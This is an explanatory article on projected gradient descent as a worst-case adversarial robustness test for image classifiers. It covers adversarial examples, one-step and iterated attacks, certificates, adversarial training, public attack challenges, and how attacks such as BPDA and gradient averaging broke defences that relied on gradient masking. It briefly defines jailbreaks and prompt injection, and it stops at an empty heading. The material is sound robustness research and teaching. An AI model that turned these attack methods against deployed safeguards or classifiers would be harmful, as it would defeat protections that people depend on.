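# Projected gradient descent as a worst-case robustness test, and why it does not carry over cleanly from images to text

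## Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets before 2017

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for the small change to an input that most damages a machine-learning model's output. In 2017 it became the standard worst-case test for image classifiers, and researchers have since tried to apply it to language models. It builds on work from 2013 to 2016, when a fairly small group of researchers, many of them at Google, showed that image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. The same group also defined numerically what counts as a small change.

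### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

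The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong a classifier is on a picture x with true class y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and then adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

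The same calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is another list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases while the weights and the other colour values stay fixed. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the colour values in the direction that raises the loss.

### The smallest change that works

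The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified picture x, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid picture. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class l, and adjusted the weighting until the network classified the picture as l.

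The search worked on every network and picture tested, and the changes were hard to see. With AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, it altered a random selection of pictures so that the network labelled them "ostrich".

They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A test with random noise would therefore have missed the problem almost completely. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

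Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, and 20.3% of the altered digits also fooled a second, smaller network. Somewhat stronger random noise never fooled the second network. The examples therefore did not depend entirely on one training run, and an attacker could sometimes succeed without access to the target network.

### Fixing the size of the change

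In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fixed the size of the change in advance and looked for the most damaging change of that size. Most later tests of image classifiers take this form, and they need a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, knows and wants. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can always replace the picture with a different one.

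In the threat model that became usual for images, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. This strong assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

What the attacker may change is a matter of distance. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Two distances are common:

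- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once.
- The l2 distance is the Euclidean one: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. The attacker can spend an l2 budget on a few large changes or on many small ones.

For CIFAR-10, the standard budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, the l2 budget is about 127, which is enough to change one colour value by half its range or every colour value by a little over 2.

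From here on, the example is an l-infinity ball with ε = 8, which contains too many images to check one by one. Away from the ends of the scale, each value has 17 possible settings, so the ball around a small photograph with 3,072 values contains roughly 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

The choice of 8 for ε, rather than 2 or 80, was not derived from theory. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of the data, reasoning that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the sensor or the file format to record. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to ε of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. There is a clear upper limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes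 that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

The budget rests on the assumption that every picture in the ball still shows the same thing as the original. If that holds, the original label is correct for every picture in the ball, and researchers can score an attack without asking a person to look at the result. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not bound by such distances. They defend the norm ball on the grounds that a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, though a model that succeeds inside it may still fail under them.

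Once the ball is specified, robust accuracy can be defined exactly as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An input counts as a failure if its ball contains even one adversarial example.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, which researchers had at first suspected arose from the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the input values. If an attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. That sum grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε.

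If a linear model has 3,072 inputs on a 0-to-1 scale and weights that all have magnitude 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per input can move the score by about 4.8 by matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.09.

Neural networks are not linear, but many of their components are close to linear over short distances, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

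x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. With ε = 8, every colour value moves up or down by 8, whichever should raise the loss according to the gradient. The attack requires one gradient computation.

In the best-known demonstration of the fast gradient sign method, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), changing each colour value by roughly one unit on the 0-to-255 scale leads a network to classify a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to raise one neural network's error rate to 89.4%. The error rate of a simple linear model that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. For that linear model the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more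 damage.

### Why one step can miss

A neural network offers no such guarantee. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original picture, and the attack moves 8 units in that direction. If the loss surface bends along the way, the attack can land on a harmless picture even though the ball contains a damaging one.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each step changes every pixel value by 1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. Their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε = 8. A variant aims for a specific wrong answer, the class the network rates least likely for the original image.

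*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares one-step and iterated attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An ordinary network classified 78.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. At ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 27.2% under a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, and to 1.8% under the iterated version. Kurakin and his colleagues then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary pictures and one-step adversarial examples. Its accuracy under the one-step attack rose to 74.5%, nearly as good as on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy under the iterated attack was only 3.0%. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore have made the problem look almost solved.

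Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced this to the shape of the loss surface. Training against a one-step attack can succeed either because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface becomes so sharply curved near each picture that a single gradient points in a useless direction. They found that the loss surface had become sharply curved. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the network trained on one-step examples. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger, which suggests that the sharp curvature was right next to the original picture.

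### Bounds from attacks and certificates

In any worst-case test, a successful attack is conclusive for its input, because anyone can check that the picture it produces lies inside the ball and that the network misclassifies it. When an attack fails, perhaps no adversarial example exists, or perhaps the search was too weak to find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the ImageNet training recipe above, 74.5% and 3.0% are both valid upper bounds, but the first is of little use once the second is known.

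A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input makes the network misclassify it, so the share of test inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Interval arithmetic is one way to get certificates with little computation. It starts from the range of values that each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could reach. If the lowest possible score for the true class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the input is certified. The ranges grow looser with each layer, so the method often fails to certify robust inputs, and a missing certificate is as inconclusive as a failed attack.

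For small networks it is possible to close the gap. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole network as a system of linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each unit that could switch state within the ball. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. They ran it on MNIST classifiers that others had trained to be robust, with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale:

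| Budget | Error under PGD | Exact error | Earlier certificate's limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Each row is a separately trained network of the same design. At the small budget, PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 test digits. At the large budget, it underestimated the error rate by nearly ten percentage points, and the older certificates overestimated it by more than that.

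Exact answers of this kind still cannot be computed for large networks, and the gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was built. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with certification in mind. At ε = 8, its accuracy is 36.69% under attack and 35.84% certified, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. However, it classifies only 53.69% of unaltered pictures correctly. The network that served as its teacher during training does better on unaltered pictures (73.55%) and under attack (41.99%), but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds each.

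The highest published scores come from these harder-to-certify networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench at 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% at ε = 8 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, and how close it is to the true figure depends on how hard those attacks are to evade.

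### Text as input

All of this relies on pixel values, which can change in small steps, such as from 120 to 121. A language model reads tokens, often pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function from token sequences of any length to a probability distribution over responses, which it produces one token at a time.

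The model first represents token number i as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects row i of the table. This row is the token's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent the token. Gradients can be computed with respect to embeddings, just as they can for pixels, but a small step away from one embedding nearly always lands on a point that belongs to no token. Attempts to define a small change to a text date from 2017.

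Two kinds of attack on language models come up often in later work. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for its user, such as a web page or email, to redirect the model.

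## 2017: projected gradient descent becomes the standard test for image classifiers

In June 2017, Mądry and four colleagues at MIT framed attacking and training a classifier as a single optimisation problem. Kurakin and his colleagues had already run iterated attacks and trained networks on one-step adversarial examples. The MIT group trained on examples from an iterated attack, projected gradient descent, and gave evidence that no other gradient-based search was likely to do much better. That evidence gave other researchers a reason to use the attack as a test.

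### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss anywhere in its norm ball:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for example every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The loss now includes θ as an argument because the weights change during training.

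The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the most damaging δ. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the harm from even that δ small. Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, which is the white-box assumption. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes this as the attacker moving second. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from the 1930s.

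If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the true class has a probability above 50% everywhere in the ball, which guarantees that the model classifies every image in the ball correctly. But a neural network's loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and no known method finds the highest one quickly, so a search may stop at a lower one.

### The algorithm

PGD approximates the inner maximum by repeating one update:

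xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The word "descent" comes from textbooks on minimisation, since increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, calls the name incorrect and prefers "ascent", but "descent" is still in common use.

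In *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, Chan (2020) derives the update by repeating the linear argument behind the fast gradient sign method at each new point and projecting after every step. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step with α = ε.

Projection onto an l-infinity ball is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method. Projection onto an l2 ball shrinks the whole change by a single factor until its length is ε. Mądry and colleagues kept only the sign of the gradient in their l-infinity attacks because the step size is easier to choose when every value moves by α, however small the gradient is. In their l2 attacks, they moved along the gradient itself and scaled each step to a fixed length.

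The step size and the number of steps have to suit the ball's radius, ε. In tests across a range of values of ε, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. In an l-infinity ball, each pixel value can then move up to 2.5ε in total. The ball is only 2ε wide, so a run can reach the boundary from any starting point in the ball and still have steps left to move along it.

PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. A tester can run it again from other random points, since different starts can reach different local maxima of the loss, and count the picture as a failure if any run succeeds. Random starts also help PGD avoid the sharp curvature that Tramèr and his colleagues had found right next to the original picture.

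### A two-pixel example

Take a classifier that reads two pixel values, a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a logit, which is a raw score before conversion to a probability:

z = 2a − b − 0.35

It gives the correct answer when z is positive. The original picture is (0.5, 0.5) and the budget is 0.1, so a and b must each stay between 0.4 and 0.6. The step size is 0.04, and the run starts from the original picture to keep the arithmetic simple.

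With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises as z falls. Because the weight on a is positive and the weight on b is negative, each step lowers a by 0.04 and raises b by 0.04. This reduces z by 0.04 × (2 + 1) = 0.12 per step until the projection limits the change.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Logit | Probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.15 | 53.7% |
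| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.03 | 50.7% |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) | −0.09 | 47.8% |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.15 | 46.3% |

The model's answer becomes wrong at the second step. The third step moves the point outside the ball, and clipping brings it back to the corner (0.40, 0.60), where the logit is lowest within the ball. A fourth step would be clipped back to the same corner. A single step of size 0.1 goes straight to this corner, so the fast gradient sign method does as well as PGD on this model. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so recomputing it adds no information.

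Now bend the surface:

z = 2a + 50(b − 0.54)² − 0.93

The logit at (0.5, 0.5) is again 0.15, and the gradient is again positive in a and negative in b, so the attack lowers a and raises b. One full step lands on (0.40, 0.60), where the logit is 0.05 because the step overshoots the value of b that minimizes it. The classifier is still right, so a one-step test would record the picture as safe. PGD first moves to (0.46, 0.54), where the logit is −0.01 and the classifier is already wrong. The slope in b is zero there, so the next two steps change only a. They reach (0.42, 0.54), where the logit is −0.09, and then (0.40, 0.54), where it is −0.13, the lowest in the ball.

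PGD would also miss the lowest point if the surface had a second, deeper valley that its path never entered. Random restarts make this less likely, but finding out how often it happens on real networks takes experiments.

### Evidence that the search is reliable

Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks of the loss around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained against PGD.

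The runs ended at many different places. Pairs of peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the changes that led to them were nearly perpendicular. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks, which shows that they were separate, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The peaks had similar losses, and none of the 100,000 runs on a picture ended with a loss far above the rest. A tester who finds one peak would therefore gain little by finding the others.

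Some of the changes that PGD found pointed, on the whole, against the gradient at the original image, so a one-step attack from that image could not have found them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher losses than PGD does. Such methods are called first-order, and the paper describes PGD as a universal "first-order adversary". If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compare this restriction to cryptography, where a security proof usually covers only attackers with realistic computing time. They justify it by arguing that engineers train nearly all neural networks with first-order methods, so an attacker is likely to depend on them too.

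The conjecture does not rule out an isolated peak, much higher than the others but with a base so narrow that random starts almost never land on it, as the authors acknowledge. It also does not cover attacks that are not first-order, such as the exact solver with which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake found errors that PGD had missed. The published histograms cover only five images from each dataset and a few networks, so the pattern might not hold for a network of a different design.

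A high loss also does not guarantee a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that even a search that perfectly maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example that exists. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and for one picture in the ball it gives the true class 11%, one other class 9% and the remaining eight 10% each. The classifier is still right, with a loss of about 2.21. For a second picture, it gives the true class 49% and one other class 51%. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.71, so the search picks the first picture over the second.

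Their remedy is to run a separate search for each wrong class, maximise that class's score minus the score of the true class, and keep the best result. An adversarial example exists exactly when the highest possible difference is positive. The choice of loss made little difference on the networks of 2017. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a difference of scores, the attack was slightly weaker than PGD on cross-entropy. It left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy.

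### Training against the attack

Training on the min-max objective requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights, and the worst-case loss contains a maximum. Danskin's theorem, published in 1966, deals with this. Let φ(θ) be the highest value of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. If exactly one change δ* reaches that value, the gradient of φ at θ is simply the gradient of g with δ* held fixed. Training therefore goes as follows:

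1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture with the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss, and start again with the next batch.

Adversarial training with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because it computes seven gradients per image for the attack and one to update the weights.

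The conditions of the theorem do not quite hold. Common network components have kinks where no gradient exists, but Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds a local peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. A training step then at least reduces the loss at that particular adversarial example.

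They wrongly claimed that when several changes tie for the maximum, the gradient at any one of them still shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), and Cevher, a co-author, teaches a one-line counterexample. In it, φ(x) is the maximum of xδ for δ between −1 and 1, which equals |x|. At x = 0, all values of δ tie. If the training step uses δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the step moves x below zero and φ rises. If it uses δ = −1, the step moves x above zero and φ also rises. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, but only assumed that it falls in the opposite direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to the use of a single adversarial example, because an adjustment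 that protects the network against one example may leave it more exposed to others.

The error seems to have had little effect in practice. In the 2017 experiments, the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues built a corrected method that uses many adversarial examples per picture, and it raised robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still gave better results on networks with the usual components, and they say current theory cannot explain why. A PGD test of a finished network does not rely on the theorem.

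### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network and a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, about ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. With ordinary training the network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the one-step attack. They then trained it against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and tested it with several attacks:

| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
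|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The last row gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy. The strongest attack fools 390 more of the 10,000 test digits than one 40-step run does. A run of 40 steps of size 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, while the ball is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one side cannot reach the other. This may be part of why restarts help. The strongest attack needs up to 20 million gradient computations for the whole test set, which is feasible on such a small network.

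For CIFAR-10 the budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and training used seven steps of size 2. The same network design with three kinds of training gave these accuracies:

| Training | Unaltered | One step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

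The network trained on one-step examples did better on pictures altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones, because that attack produces a very restricted set of changes and the network had learned to recognise them. It classified no pictures correctly under PGD. The PGD-trained network was the only one of the three with substantial accuracy under PGD, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory".

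Adversarial training made the network more robust but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight percentage points. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still list adversarial training among the most effective methods for making networks robust, and still describe this trade-off as a problem.

Adversarial examples lowered accuracy less when they were made using a different network. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a separately trained copy of each network with PGD and tested the original on the resulting images, its accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

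### Network capacity

Robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between classes than ordinary classification does. A straight line may separate two groups of points in the plane but still cut through the squares of half-width ε around them, in which case the boundary has to bend to avoid the squares.

Mądry and colleagues tested this by changing the size of the networks. On MNIST they started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every picture when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10 they compared a network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. After PGD training, the narrow network classified 79.4% of unaltered pictures correctly and the wide one 87.3%.

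Extra width raised accuracy under 20-step PGD much less, from 43.7% to 45.8%. The loss on the attacked training pictures fell from 1.11 to 0.0218, which means the probability given to the true class rose from about 33% to 98%. The wide network had therefore almost solved the min-max problem on its training pictures, but it still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures it had not seen. Capacity was necessary, but generalisation to new pictures was by then the larger obstacle.

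### Outside the training budget

The MNIST network learned to use only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, each filter compared a pixel with a threshold and output zero for anything below it, so a change of up to 0.3 to a dark enough pixel had no effect on the rest of the network. When Mądry and colleagues built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

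The trained network's accuracy dropped sharply when the attack budget exceeded the 0.3 used in training, perhaps because the thresholds fitted that exact number. In l2 tests, PGD found hardly any adversarial examples even with a budget of 4.5, and the first version of the paper presented this as significant resistance. Such high accuracy was not believable, because changes of that size can alter which digit a person sees. The revised version reports that PGD had badly overestimated the network's l2 robustness. An attack that used only the network's answers, without gradients, did far more damage.

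The probable cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. A filter's output is flat below its threshold, so the gradient there is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The conjecture about first-order attacks may still hold, since other gradient-based attacks would fail for the same reason, but a good score under PGD is then weak evidence of robust accuracy.

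### The public challenges

To test the conjecture, the MIT group held a contest for outsiders to find a better attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, published the training code and design of a PGD-trained network but kept its weights secret. Anyone could submit an altered copy of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel more than 0.3 from its original value. The organisers checked this limit with a script and measured the network's accuracy on the altered digits. They had also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that outsiders could later confirm that the network had not been changed.

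The best attack without access to the weights reduced accuracy to 92.76%. In October 2017 the group released the weights, which made the contest white-box. The starting entry was PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021 the leaderboard had twelve better attacks, and the best reduced accuracy to 88.00%. Nearly four years of work had thus uncovered errors on 162 more of the 10,000 digits, compared with the 290 added by going from one PGD run to 50. The group stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

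*CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had the same rules and a budget of 8. Its network had 47.04% accuracy under one 20-step PGD run and 45.21% with ten restarts. By August 2018, the best white-box attack had reduced accuracy to 44.71%, half a point below the ten-restart result.

For these two networks, PGD with restarts came within two percentage points of the best submitted attack. This is good evidence for the conjecture on l-infinity balls of the size used in training, though the true robust accuracy could still be lower.

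### What made PGD usable as a benchmark

PGD worked as a common test because several things were true of image classification at once:

- The input is continuous, or close to it. Image files store whole numbers, but rounding shifts a value by at most half a unit, which is small next to a budget of 8. To run PGD on text, researchers later had to replace the choice of tokens with quantities that can change gradually.
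- The projection is exact and cheap. Clipping 3,072 numbers takes almost no time compared with a gradient computation, and every picture it returns is one that the threat model allows.
- The gradients are informative. They lead from almost any starting point to a peak about as high as the others. From 2018 on, researchers broke a series of defences that had looked strong under gradient-based tests because their gradients were misleading.
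- The budget roughly preserves the label.
- Success is unambiguous. A program can check whether the network's answer differs from the label and whether the change stays within the budget.

Whether the original label still applies to an altered image depends on the size of the budget, and no algorithm can check it. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.7, measured only with the one-step attack. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit the same grey, so the true accuracy could not have been near 70%. A stronger search would have exposed the error, but the test would still have been meaningless with a budget that large.

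A limit on the size of pixel changes covers only one kind of change an attacker might make. Lecture slides from MIT on the same work list rotations and shifts as others, and describe the choice of which changes to allow as "important (but we put it aside)". Image researchers could put it aside because small changes to pixel values were already enough to fool ordinary networks.

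## From 2018: how the image test failed and was repaired

By 2018, iterated attacks such as PGD were the normal test for a new defence of an image classifier, and many new defences did well against them. In early 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly found errors in most of these evaluations. The usual cause was gradient masking, where the gradients gave PGD no useful direction, so it found few adversarial examples and the defence looked strong.

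### Gradient masking in published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed white-box robustness for all nine but gave no certificates. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the threat model in each original paper.

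They described three forms of masking:

- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are wrong. The usual reason is that the defence contains a step such as rounding, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Numerical errors can have the same effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random on every run. A gradient from one run may be no guide to the next.
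- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** come from defences that run a long chain of computations before classifying. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000.

### Recovering a useful gradient

Thermometer encoding is a defence with shattered gradients. It replaces each colour value with a row of on/off digits, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Its designers wrote their own white-box attack, which worked on the digits. Under this attack, with a budget of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack had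 done worse despite having access to the network, which suggested that it was faulty.

Athalye and colleagues used a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defence unchanged to get the network's answer, but when computing the gradient it replaces the jumping step with a smooth function that approximates it. For thermometer encoding, this function has a ramp where the original has a jump. Many other defences clean up the picture before classifying it, and the cleaned picture is close to the original, so the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

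Suppose a defence for the two-pixel classifier with logit z = 2a − b − 0.35 first rounds both pixel values to the nearest 0.1. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient through the rounding is zero, so PGD never moves and the classifier looks robust. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so each step lowers a and raises b by 0.04, as before. The first step reaches (0.46, 0.54), which rounds back to (0.5, 0.5), and the answer is still right. The second reaches (0.42, 0.58), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6), where the logit is −0.15 and the answer is wrong.

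BPDA reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against the designers' weaker attack.

The attack on random defences averaged the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. One of these defences resized each photograph at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as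 successful.

Attackers can also get around long chains of computation with a change of variable. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean up a picture by using a generative model to replace it with a similar one that looks more like the training data. An attacker can write the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the clean-up leaves alone, and then search over z, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the clean-up. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for Defense-GAN this way, but its imperfect clean-up tended to spoil them by accident. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of digits.

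| Defence | Form of masking | Way round it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Image clean-up (five kinds) | Shattered, some also random | BPDA, averaging | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Random removal of network units | Stochastic | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | Averaging | 0% |
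| PixelDefend | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

The figures are for each defence without adversarial training. Datasets and budgets differ, so the rows do not rank the defences against each other.

The other two defences were adversarial training against PGD and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below the figure originally reported. They recommend tests for masking, and note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of them.

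Six of the seven successful attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them against a particular defence after all its details were fixed. The seventh got past the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples made against the original classifier alone. Adaptive attacks take a long time to develop. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

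### Sanity checks

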